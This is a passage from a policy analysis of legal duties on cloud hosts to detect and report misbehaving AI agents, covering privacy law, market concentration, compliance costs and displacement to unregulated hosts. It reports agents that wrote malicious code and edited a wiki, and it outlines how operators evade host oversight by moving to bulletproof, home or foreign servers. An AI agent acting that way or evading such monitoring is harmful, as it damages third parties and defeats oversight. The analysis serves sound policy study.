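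The same line separates what a host observes about an agent from what it infers, so a law could require hosts to report the facts and leave reporting the inferences voluntary. The police and the model service would then sometimes not receive the host's opinion, though they could often form their own from the records. Lu acknowledges the wider trade-off that the easiest things to measure are often not the best signs of danger.

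Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some encryption software as speech since the 1990s. Providers also base their public promises on encryption, so a compulsory backdoor would make them contradict those promises. She considers a backdoor into every account too broad because only a fraction of the data could reveal misuse, and criminals could add their own encryption. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never ruled.

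This is the least certain part of Lu's analysis. As she notes, several scholars think that code that merely does a job is not speech. Congress has also required telephone companies since 1994 to build networks that allow authorised police wiretaps, although the law does not require them to decrypt calls when they lack the key. The practical objection to a backdoor is stronger than the constitutional one. A backdoor would weaken the protection of every hospital and law firm on the cloud, because a thief who found it could use it too.

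### What an American host may pass on

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a host may disclose more tightly than what it may look at. Its ban on unauthorised access to stored communications does not apply to the company providing the service, so a US host that changed its terms could probably inspect the memory of tenants' machines without breaking the ban. However, separate wiretapping rules limit the interception of messages in transit.

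The Act's ban on voluntarily disclosing customers' content applies to every recipient, including the victim of an attack. Besides the exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the host's own rights or property, a host may share content if the customer agrees. It may also give the police content that it found inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. This last exception would cover stolen passwords that an engineer notices while repairing a disk, but it is unlikely to cover content found by software that the host installed to look for crimes.

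The looser rules for account and traffic records can have odd results. In the DseWiki case, Microsoft could have told the wiki's moderator which customer was responsible under the Act, but it probably could not have volunteered the name to the police, because nobody was in danger.

Investigators can compel a provider to disclose more. They need a subpoena for basic account details, a court order based on specific facts for most other records, and generally a warrant for content. They can also tell a provider to preserve a customer's data for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply. Kerr has argued that copying someone's files in this way is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, even if nobody reads them. A law that lets officials order providers to save evidence should therefore limit each order to one server and a few hours, and let the provider delete the copy if no legal request follows.

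### What EU law permits

EU data-protection law protects the people the data is about, so it covers a hospital's patients as well as a tenant who rents a server in her own name. It does not cover a company's trade secrets, which have separate legal protection.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a host to have a legal ground for how it chooses to use its own billing and security records. The regulation accepts network security as a legitimate reason if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, and gives stopping denial-of-service attacks as an example. A firewall that looks for floods and scans fits this description well, but keeping records of every connection for years in case they prove useful does not.

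The host has much less freedom with the files on a tenant's server. It normally handles personal data in them only on the tenant's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. So a European host could not read its tenants' memory on its own initiative to look for misbehaving agents. If a law required it to do so, the host would have to tell the tenant first, unless that law forbade the notice for important reasons of public interest.

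The EU's ePrivacy Directive adds stricter rules for public communications services such as email. It protects the confidentiality of messages and their traffic data. It probably doesn't cover plain server rental, but it would cover a cloud company's email service. In 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exception to these rules so that messaging services could keep voluntarily scanning for child abuse material.

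European governments cannot remove these limits just by passing a law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may not make hosting companies keep personal data about all their users indiscriminately. It allowed governments to order automated analysis of everybody's communications traffic only during a serious threat to national security, and only if a court or independent body can review the decision. But it accepted orders to quickly preserve particular data to investigate serious crime. The ruling and the Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring duties leave European legislators little room to order continuous scanning of all tenants. A duty to save one tenant's records after a complaint would be much easier to defend.

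### Ways to monitor less

A law could limit hosts to monitoring usage data, such as machine sizes, hours and traffic volumes. This is the safest choice under Lu's analysis, and it would still reveal traffic floods, scans and runaway spending. But it would miss many agents whose misbehavior doesn't noticeably change their usage, such as those that wrote malicious code in the tests by Li and colleagues.

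Hosts could look at content only when they have a specific reason to suspect one tenant. Goemans and colleagues suggest this for hosts that serve models, but add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether monitoring by cloud companies is legally or commercially feasible. A credible complaint that matches the host's traffic records would be a better reason to look than an automated alert, because it starts with actual harm. A host that wants to look in order to help the police should wait for a warrant. This approach misses agents that do no visible harm until it is too late, and the wait for a warrant could last hours. In the meantime, the host can limit the damage by blocking the attack and saving the evidence without reading it.

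Lu hopes that future chips will report only the result of a check, such as how much computing a customer used or whether the customer complied with a rule. American law offers some support for such checks. The Supreme Court has held that having a trained dog sniff luggage for drugs is not a search, because the sniff discloses only whether there is contraband inside. But an alert about an agent could be triggered by a security researcher's work or a shop's busy price-comparison program, and the Court's reasoning would not cover a detector that also reports lawful activity. The detector would also miss misbehaviour its designers had not anticipated, and a tenant would struggle to challenge a false alarm because nobody could see what had triggered it.

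Deleting records early protects tenants from later data thefts and government requests, but the later an incident is discovered, the more evidence is lost. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases on 20 July, 11 days after the agents first ran code at Modal, so records kept for 30 days would have been enough. The last edits on DseWiki were on 22 June, but the researchers didn't find them until late August, when a host with a 30-day limit would already have deleted its records. Hosts could delete content within days unless they have a specific reason to keep it, and keep addresses and times for about three months. In Europe, *La Quadrature du Net* makes it doubtful that a government could require the longer period for every tenant, but a host might justify it on security grounds.

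Audits barely weaken detection. An outside auditor could sample the occasions when staff opened a tenant's files and check whether each had a recorded reason. The auditor would need only the access log and the reasons, not the files themselves. The main risk is publishing too much, since a criminal who knew the alarm thresholds in detail could stay below them.

If the host tells tenants afterwards that someone has looked at their content, they can correct mistakes and inform their own patients or clients. A criminal tenant would also learn that the host is watching, and may move other agents elsewhere. The host could give notice within 30 days and ask a judge for more time if an investigation is still running. By then it would have saved the evidence, so the main loss would be the chance to find related agents that nobody had yet found.

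### Hosts that already watch for their own reasons

Supporters of monitoring have a good reply to many of these objections, which is that providers already look for fraud, stolen cards and attacks to protect their own business. Provider contracts also forbid illegal use, and courts have accepted a company's interest in its reputation as a private reason to search. On this view, a law would only require providers to do more consistently what they already do.

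The reply is largely right about usage records. A host that must check its traffic logs after a complaint is using data it already has, for a purpose close to its own. In the United States, the third-party doctrine probably covers most of those records, and in Europe the host can rely on network security as its legal basis.

The reply is much weaker for content. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and allowed them to test others. The railways had tried to curb drug use before the rules existed and had economic reasons to do so. The Supreme Court still treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged and endorsed them. The Tenth Circuit relied on this in *Ackerman* when it rejected the idea that a private motive is enough to keep a search private.

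*Skinner* is also a concern for anyone designing a safe harbour. A law that freed hosts from liability only if they scanned their tenants' files would not formally order a search, but a court might see it as the same kind of encouragement. A safe harbour based on responding to complaints carries less of that risk, because hosts can meet its conditions using traffic and account records.

The Court upheld the railways' tests as reasonable without a warrant because of the danger of train crashes. A government could similarly argue that scanning for dangerous agents serves public safety. But the railway workers had chosen jobs in a closely regulated industry, and the tests detected only alcohol and drugs. A scan of a hospital's server would expose patients who had made no such choice, and could reveal almost anything about them.

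## Costs, competition and moves to unregulated hosts

A cloud company with tens of thousands of engineers and a sandbox host with twenty staff could face the same legal duty to detect and report misbehaving agents. The cost would be minor for the large company, but the small one might have to raise its prices, drop customers or close. Most of the tenants it lost would go to the largest clouds, which already sell most of the world's rented computing power and have invested in the companies whose agents run on it. Some would go to hosts that ignore the law.

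### The market in late 2026

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The market shares below come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | Share of spending | Role in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | Trains its own models and has invested in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 19% | Trains its own models and has invested in OpenAI |
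| Google | 16% | Develops Gemini and has invested in Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 4% | Develops Qwen |
| Oracle | 4% | Rents computing power to OpenAI |
| SpaceX | 3% | Develops Grok through xAI, which it bought in 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2% | Develops Claude |
| CoreWeave | 2% | Rents AI chips to developers |

The three largest cloud providers have 61% of the market. Their combined share fell by only one percentage point in a year because Google gained as much as AWS lost. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. Anthropic is now both a customer and a competitor of AWS, and Amazon has invested in it.

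Specialised hosts can grow quickly. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Sandbox hosts are much smaller. E2B raised $21 million in July 2025, and Modal raised $87 million that September.

Competition authorities in Britain and the EU have both investigated the two largest cloud providers, AWS and Microsoft. Together they receive up to 70% of what UK customers spend on cloud services, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*, and customers face technical and commercial barriers to switching. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its inquiry on 31 July 2025. CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* records the inquiry's recommendation that the authority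 consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted non-binding promises about interoperability and the fees for moving data out, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, but not of AWS, as Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reports.

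The EU may also regulate AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest digital platforms. On 25 June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both are "gatekeepers" under the Act. Neither meets the Act's usual size thresholds, but the Commission cites high switching costs and says AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It planned to make the designation final in November (Stan, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, 2026), but does not appear to have done so by early December. AWS objects that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could discourage investment.

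### What a fixed cost does to a small host

If a new duty cost every host $2 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a host that earns $20 million and 0.002% for one that earns $100 billion. AWS's revenue is now running at $184 billion a year.

Part of the cost of handling complaints is fixed. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, or five allowing for holidays. If each costs $100,000 a year, the host pays $500,000 a year however few complaints it receives.

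The US Commerce Department was still asking companies what its proposed customer checks would cost them when *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) described the proposal. Better evidence comes from banks. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined what 11 banks spent on complying with money-laundering rules. The rules cost each of the three smallest banks about 2% of its operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1%. This gap was much smaller than the 5,000-fold difference in the example because the small banks ran much cheaper compliance programmes. One of the 11 banks spent only about $14,000 in the year. A rule that lets small hosts run cheaper programmes too would hurt them much less than one that requires every host to have the same staff and software.

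Customers may also drop small suppliers because they see them as legally riskier. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites that buy advertising, visitor statistics and similar services from outside companies. In the week after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

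A website can replace a statistics tool in an afternoon, but a company may need months to change cloud providers. Small hosts would therefore probably lose customers more slowly than suppliers of statistics tools did, but they might take more than a year to win them back.

In 2023 a commentator in the technology newsletter Interconnected predicted that customer checks would make the biggest cloud providers bigger, and pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted such checks. The big providers already serve banks, so they know how to satisfy auditors. The commentator still supported the checks, partly because a regulator would have to supervise only a handful of large providers, compared with more than 4,000 US banks. That advantage doesn't apply to agents, which can run on any small host.

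### Customers who are not worth the trouble

A host can save money by dropping customers it might have to investigate. If a bicycle shop pays $100 a year for its server, the host might make $20 in profit. A false alarm that takes an analyst half an hour, at $80 an hour, costs the host $40, or two years' profit from the shop. A host that has to investigate every alert therefore has a reason to drop the shop after the first one.

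Banks have behaved in much this way, a practice called de-risking. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border, where cash businesses are common. About 80% had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk, and about the same share had limited or refused accounts for customers who drew closer attention from regulators. In 2013 Barclays told many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families, won a temporary injunction by arguing that Barclays was abusing a dominant position.

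Whole countries can lose access to cross-border banking. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) report in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that the number of banks providing cross-border services to other banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak controls on illicit money. Regulators may have wanted this, and some of the customers near the Mexican border may have been laundering money, but honest businesses in such countries lose their banks too.

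The comparison with banks applies best to a duty to monitor, because banks must monitor every account and risk large fines for what they miss. A host that only has to answer complaints has less reason to drop a customer nobody has complained about.

### Hosts that compete with their tenants

A duty to monitor would give large cloud providers more information about their rivals. For example, a start-up that trains language models might rent chips from a provider that also sells them. The provider already knows from its bills how many chips the start-up uses. Detailed monitoring could also show when the start-up begins a training run, which other model services it tests and how fast its traffic is growing, all of which would be useful to the provider's product managers.

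Amazon has faced this accusation in its retail business. In 2020 the European Commission preliminarily found that Amazon used non-public data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail decisions. Amazon did not accept the finding, but in 2022 it made a binding promise to stop using such data. No comparable finding exists about AWS, but the case shows why a tenant might want more than a cloud provider's assurance that only the security team looks at the data.

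A cloud provider can also hurt a rival by suspending its service. Parler accused AWS of favouring Twitter, but the judge was not persuaded. No well-known case shows a provider inventing a security problem to remove a competitor, and doing so would frighten its other customers. Staff are more likely to show a subtler bias, such as giving a partner the benefit of the doubt but freezing a rival's server at once.

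A cloud provider may also be too lenient with a customer it partly owns. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Nearly all the edits on DseWiki came from Azure. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft noticed them or held back, but an abuse team deciding whether to suspend such a customer is in an awkward position. The CMA expects competition in the cloud to depend more on AI because of the close links between cloud providers and model developers, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*.

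Separating the abuse desk from the rest of the company would reduce these conflicts. Abuse staff would not report to a sales or product manager, and their pay would not depend on revenue. Sales and product staff would have no access to the desk's records. Staff could still share information informally, so the company would also have to log who opened which file. US telephone law has contained a similar rule since 1996. A carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information in order to provide a service may use it only for that service, not for its own marketing.

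If AWS and Azure were designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, Article 6(2) would forbid them to use non-public data that business customers generate on their services to compete with those customers. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* proposes applying that article to cloud providers, along with a principle of "cloud neutrality" based on the Act's protection for users who want to switch services. Easier switching would also help a customer who had lost a dispute with the provider's abuse team.

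Microsoft can separate its abuse desk from its sales and product teams at little cost, but a host with twenty staff cannot, because the engineer who reads complaints may also design the product. Such a host also has less need for separation, since it seldom competes with its tenants across many markets. If a conflict does arise, it can ask an outsider to decide. Separation also does little to address conflicts of interest that come from ownership, because an abuse desk that is independent of the sales team still belongs to a company with a stake in the tenant. An outside reviewer is therefore the better safeguard at a large cloud too when a dispute involves a partner or a direct rival.

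### Where an unwelcome agent can go

One alternative for an operator whose agent loses its server is a "bulletproof" host, which sells servers with a promise to ignore complaints. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) analysed the internal databases of one such company, MaxiDed, after police had seized its servers. MaxiDed was largely a marketplace for servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so closing off one supplier would have made little difference.

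Governments have tried sanctions against such companies. The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian bulletproof host, in July 2025. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company, alleging that Aeza had used Hypercore to move its internet addresses out of reach of the sanctions. An agent could change hosts many times in the more than four months between the two actions.

Operators can also do without a cloud host, since an agent that calls a hosted model can run on a laptop at home. But the home internet provider knows the subscriber's name and address, so a criminal who does this gives up some anonymity. Criminals who want to stay anonymous can use someone else's machine or account, as the July agents did, and stricter checks on new customers make stolen accounts more valuable.

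Running a downloadable model also removes the model service from the chain, but it takes more hardware. One of Bollinger and colleagues' experts considered eight chips the minimum. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, these would cost $576 a day, nearly eight times the $75 that a very active agent might spend on a hosted model. An operator with dozens of agents could share the chips among them and pay much less per agent, so the extra cost would discourage a lone amateur more than an organised group.

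Finally, an operator can rent from an ordinary host abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, found that six American and Chinese cloud companies had 187 "cloud regions", or clusters of data centres, in 39 countries in October 2023. AI chips were available in 30 of those countries. Thousands of smaller hosts, which they did not count, also rent out ordinary servers.

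Operators of misbehaving agents can easily change hosts, despite the high switching costs that worry competition authorities. An agent that consists of a program and a few passwords can move in minutes, while a hospital with years of records on Azure would need more than a week. Duties on the big cloud providers therefore constrain honest customers more than criminals.

### What moving costs an offender

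Supporters of duties on hosts reply that moving, even if possible, is expensive for offenders. According to Dourado, hosts that ignore complaints could charge up to ten times the normal price. Noroozian and colleagues found that MaxiDed's profit margins were very slim, and concluded that even a small rise in its costs might have made the business unsustainable. Most of its suppliers were ordinary hosting companies, so requiring them to act on complaints could have raised its costs.

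Moving to an unregulated host can also make harmful traffic easier to block. Blocking a small bulletproof host, unlike blocking AWS, would hurt few legitimate customers, and blocklists already include networks that criminals control.

The best evidence on how long the benefit lasts comes from "booters", services that flood a website with traffic for a fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data to study the effects of police action. When police closed a single booter, attacks fell only briefly. After an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined several closures with arrests, attacks worldwide fell by a third for at least ten weeks. The drop was useful but temporary, which suggests that hosts and police would have to act together and keep doing so. Many booter customers were amateurs who gave up easily, but a state-backed group would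 not.

Whether displacement cancels the benefit depends on how many offenders move and how much harm they do afterwards:

harm that remains = m × h

Here m is the share of offenders who move instead of giving up, and h is the harm each does after moving, relative to before. If 70% move and each then does 80% as much harm, 56% of the original harm remains, so the duty has prevented 44%. But if the new host ignores complaints, their agents may run for longer. If each offender then does 150% as much harm as before, the duty raises total harm to 105% of its original level. Nobody has measured m or h for AI agents.

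The calculation applies only to people who want to cause harm. OpenAI did not want to attack Hugging Face, and an honest operator whose agent misbehaves will not look for a host that ignores complaints. Few of these tenants will move to avoid a duty on hosts, unless it drives them away with false alarms and high prices.

### Fitting the duty to the host

Exempting small hosts would protect them, but it would also attract criminals to them. More than half of the world's spam depended on McColo, which was tiny compared with today's clouds. Atlantic Council (2026) warns that newer cloud companies focused on AI may lack the mature security operations of the largest providers. Its brief concerns flaws in the companies' own systems, but the same inexperienced staff would have to deal with misbehaving tenants.

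A sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports an unusual number of companies with 49 employees in France, where many labour rules begin at 50. A host could split into several companies to stay below a threshold.

It would be better to apply only the cheap duties to every host. Even a host with three employees can publish a contact address and have its software save records when a complaint arrives. Expensive duties, such as keeping staff on duty at night, could be compulsory only above a certain size or level of risk. A regulator could measure risk by confirmed complaints per thousand servers, which would catch a small host full of criminals and spare a large, careful one. Size is a poor substitute for this measure because infection rates varied widely among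 internet providers of similar size. The regulator would still need to send test complaints to find hosts that don't confirm valid ones.

Small hosts could also share an abuse desk. If ten of them split the $500,000 cost of the round-the-clock desk, each would pay $50,000, or 0.25% of revenue for a host that earns $20 million. Its staff could notice when the same agent appeared at several hosts. AbuseHUB already pools reports for Dutch internet providers, though each provider still acts on its own.

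Sharing detection software is riskier, because one faulty update could cause all ten hosts to flag innocent tenants at once. If AWS sold the software, small hosts would also be paying a competitor to monitor their customers. A non-profit owned by the hosts would avoid that problem, but it would need the same limits on using tenants' data as any single host.

Governments could easily undo these savings when they buy cloud services. Tech Policy Press reports that smaller cloud providers already consider public procurement a barrier to competition. If a ministry rented only from hosts with an expensive security certificate, most of its contracts would go to the largest providers. The ministry could instead ask for each host's results on the regulator's test complaints, which would cost the host almost nothing.

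None of this applies to a host abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a state can enforce rules much more easily on data centres in its own territory. In their census, 49 of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips were in China and the United States. An agreement between a few countries could therefore cover most of the large clouds' chips, but it would do much less about agents on ordinary servers.

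American rules that reach into other countries also cause resentment. According to Allison and Triolo, French experts advising President Macron warned in 2024 that the US customer checks could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo recommend that AI developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information, while cloud companies would only confirm that a report had been made. They admit that such agreements between governments take a long time, and that Washington struggled to bring even the Netherlands and Japan into its chip controls.

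For agents, countries could start with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a narrower agreement that about 80 countries have already joined. It lets one member ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, while the first prepares a formal request. Members also keep a contact point open day and night. If the bicycle shop's server were in another member country, the police could use this procedure to save its records before the host deleted them. The procedure would not stop the agent, and police could not use it to save records in Russia or China, which have not joined. Networks can still refuse traffic from a Russian or Chinese host that ignores complaints, but this also cuts off the host's honest customers.
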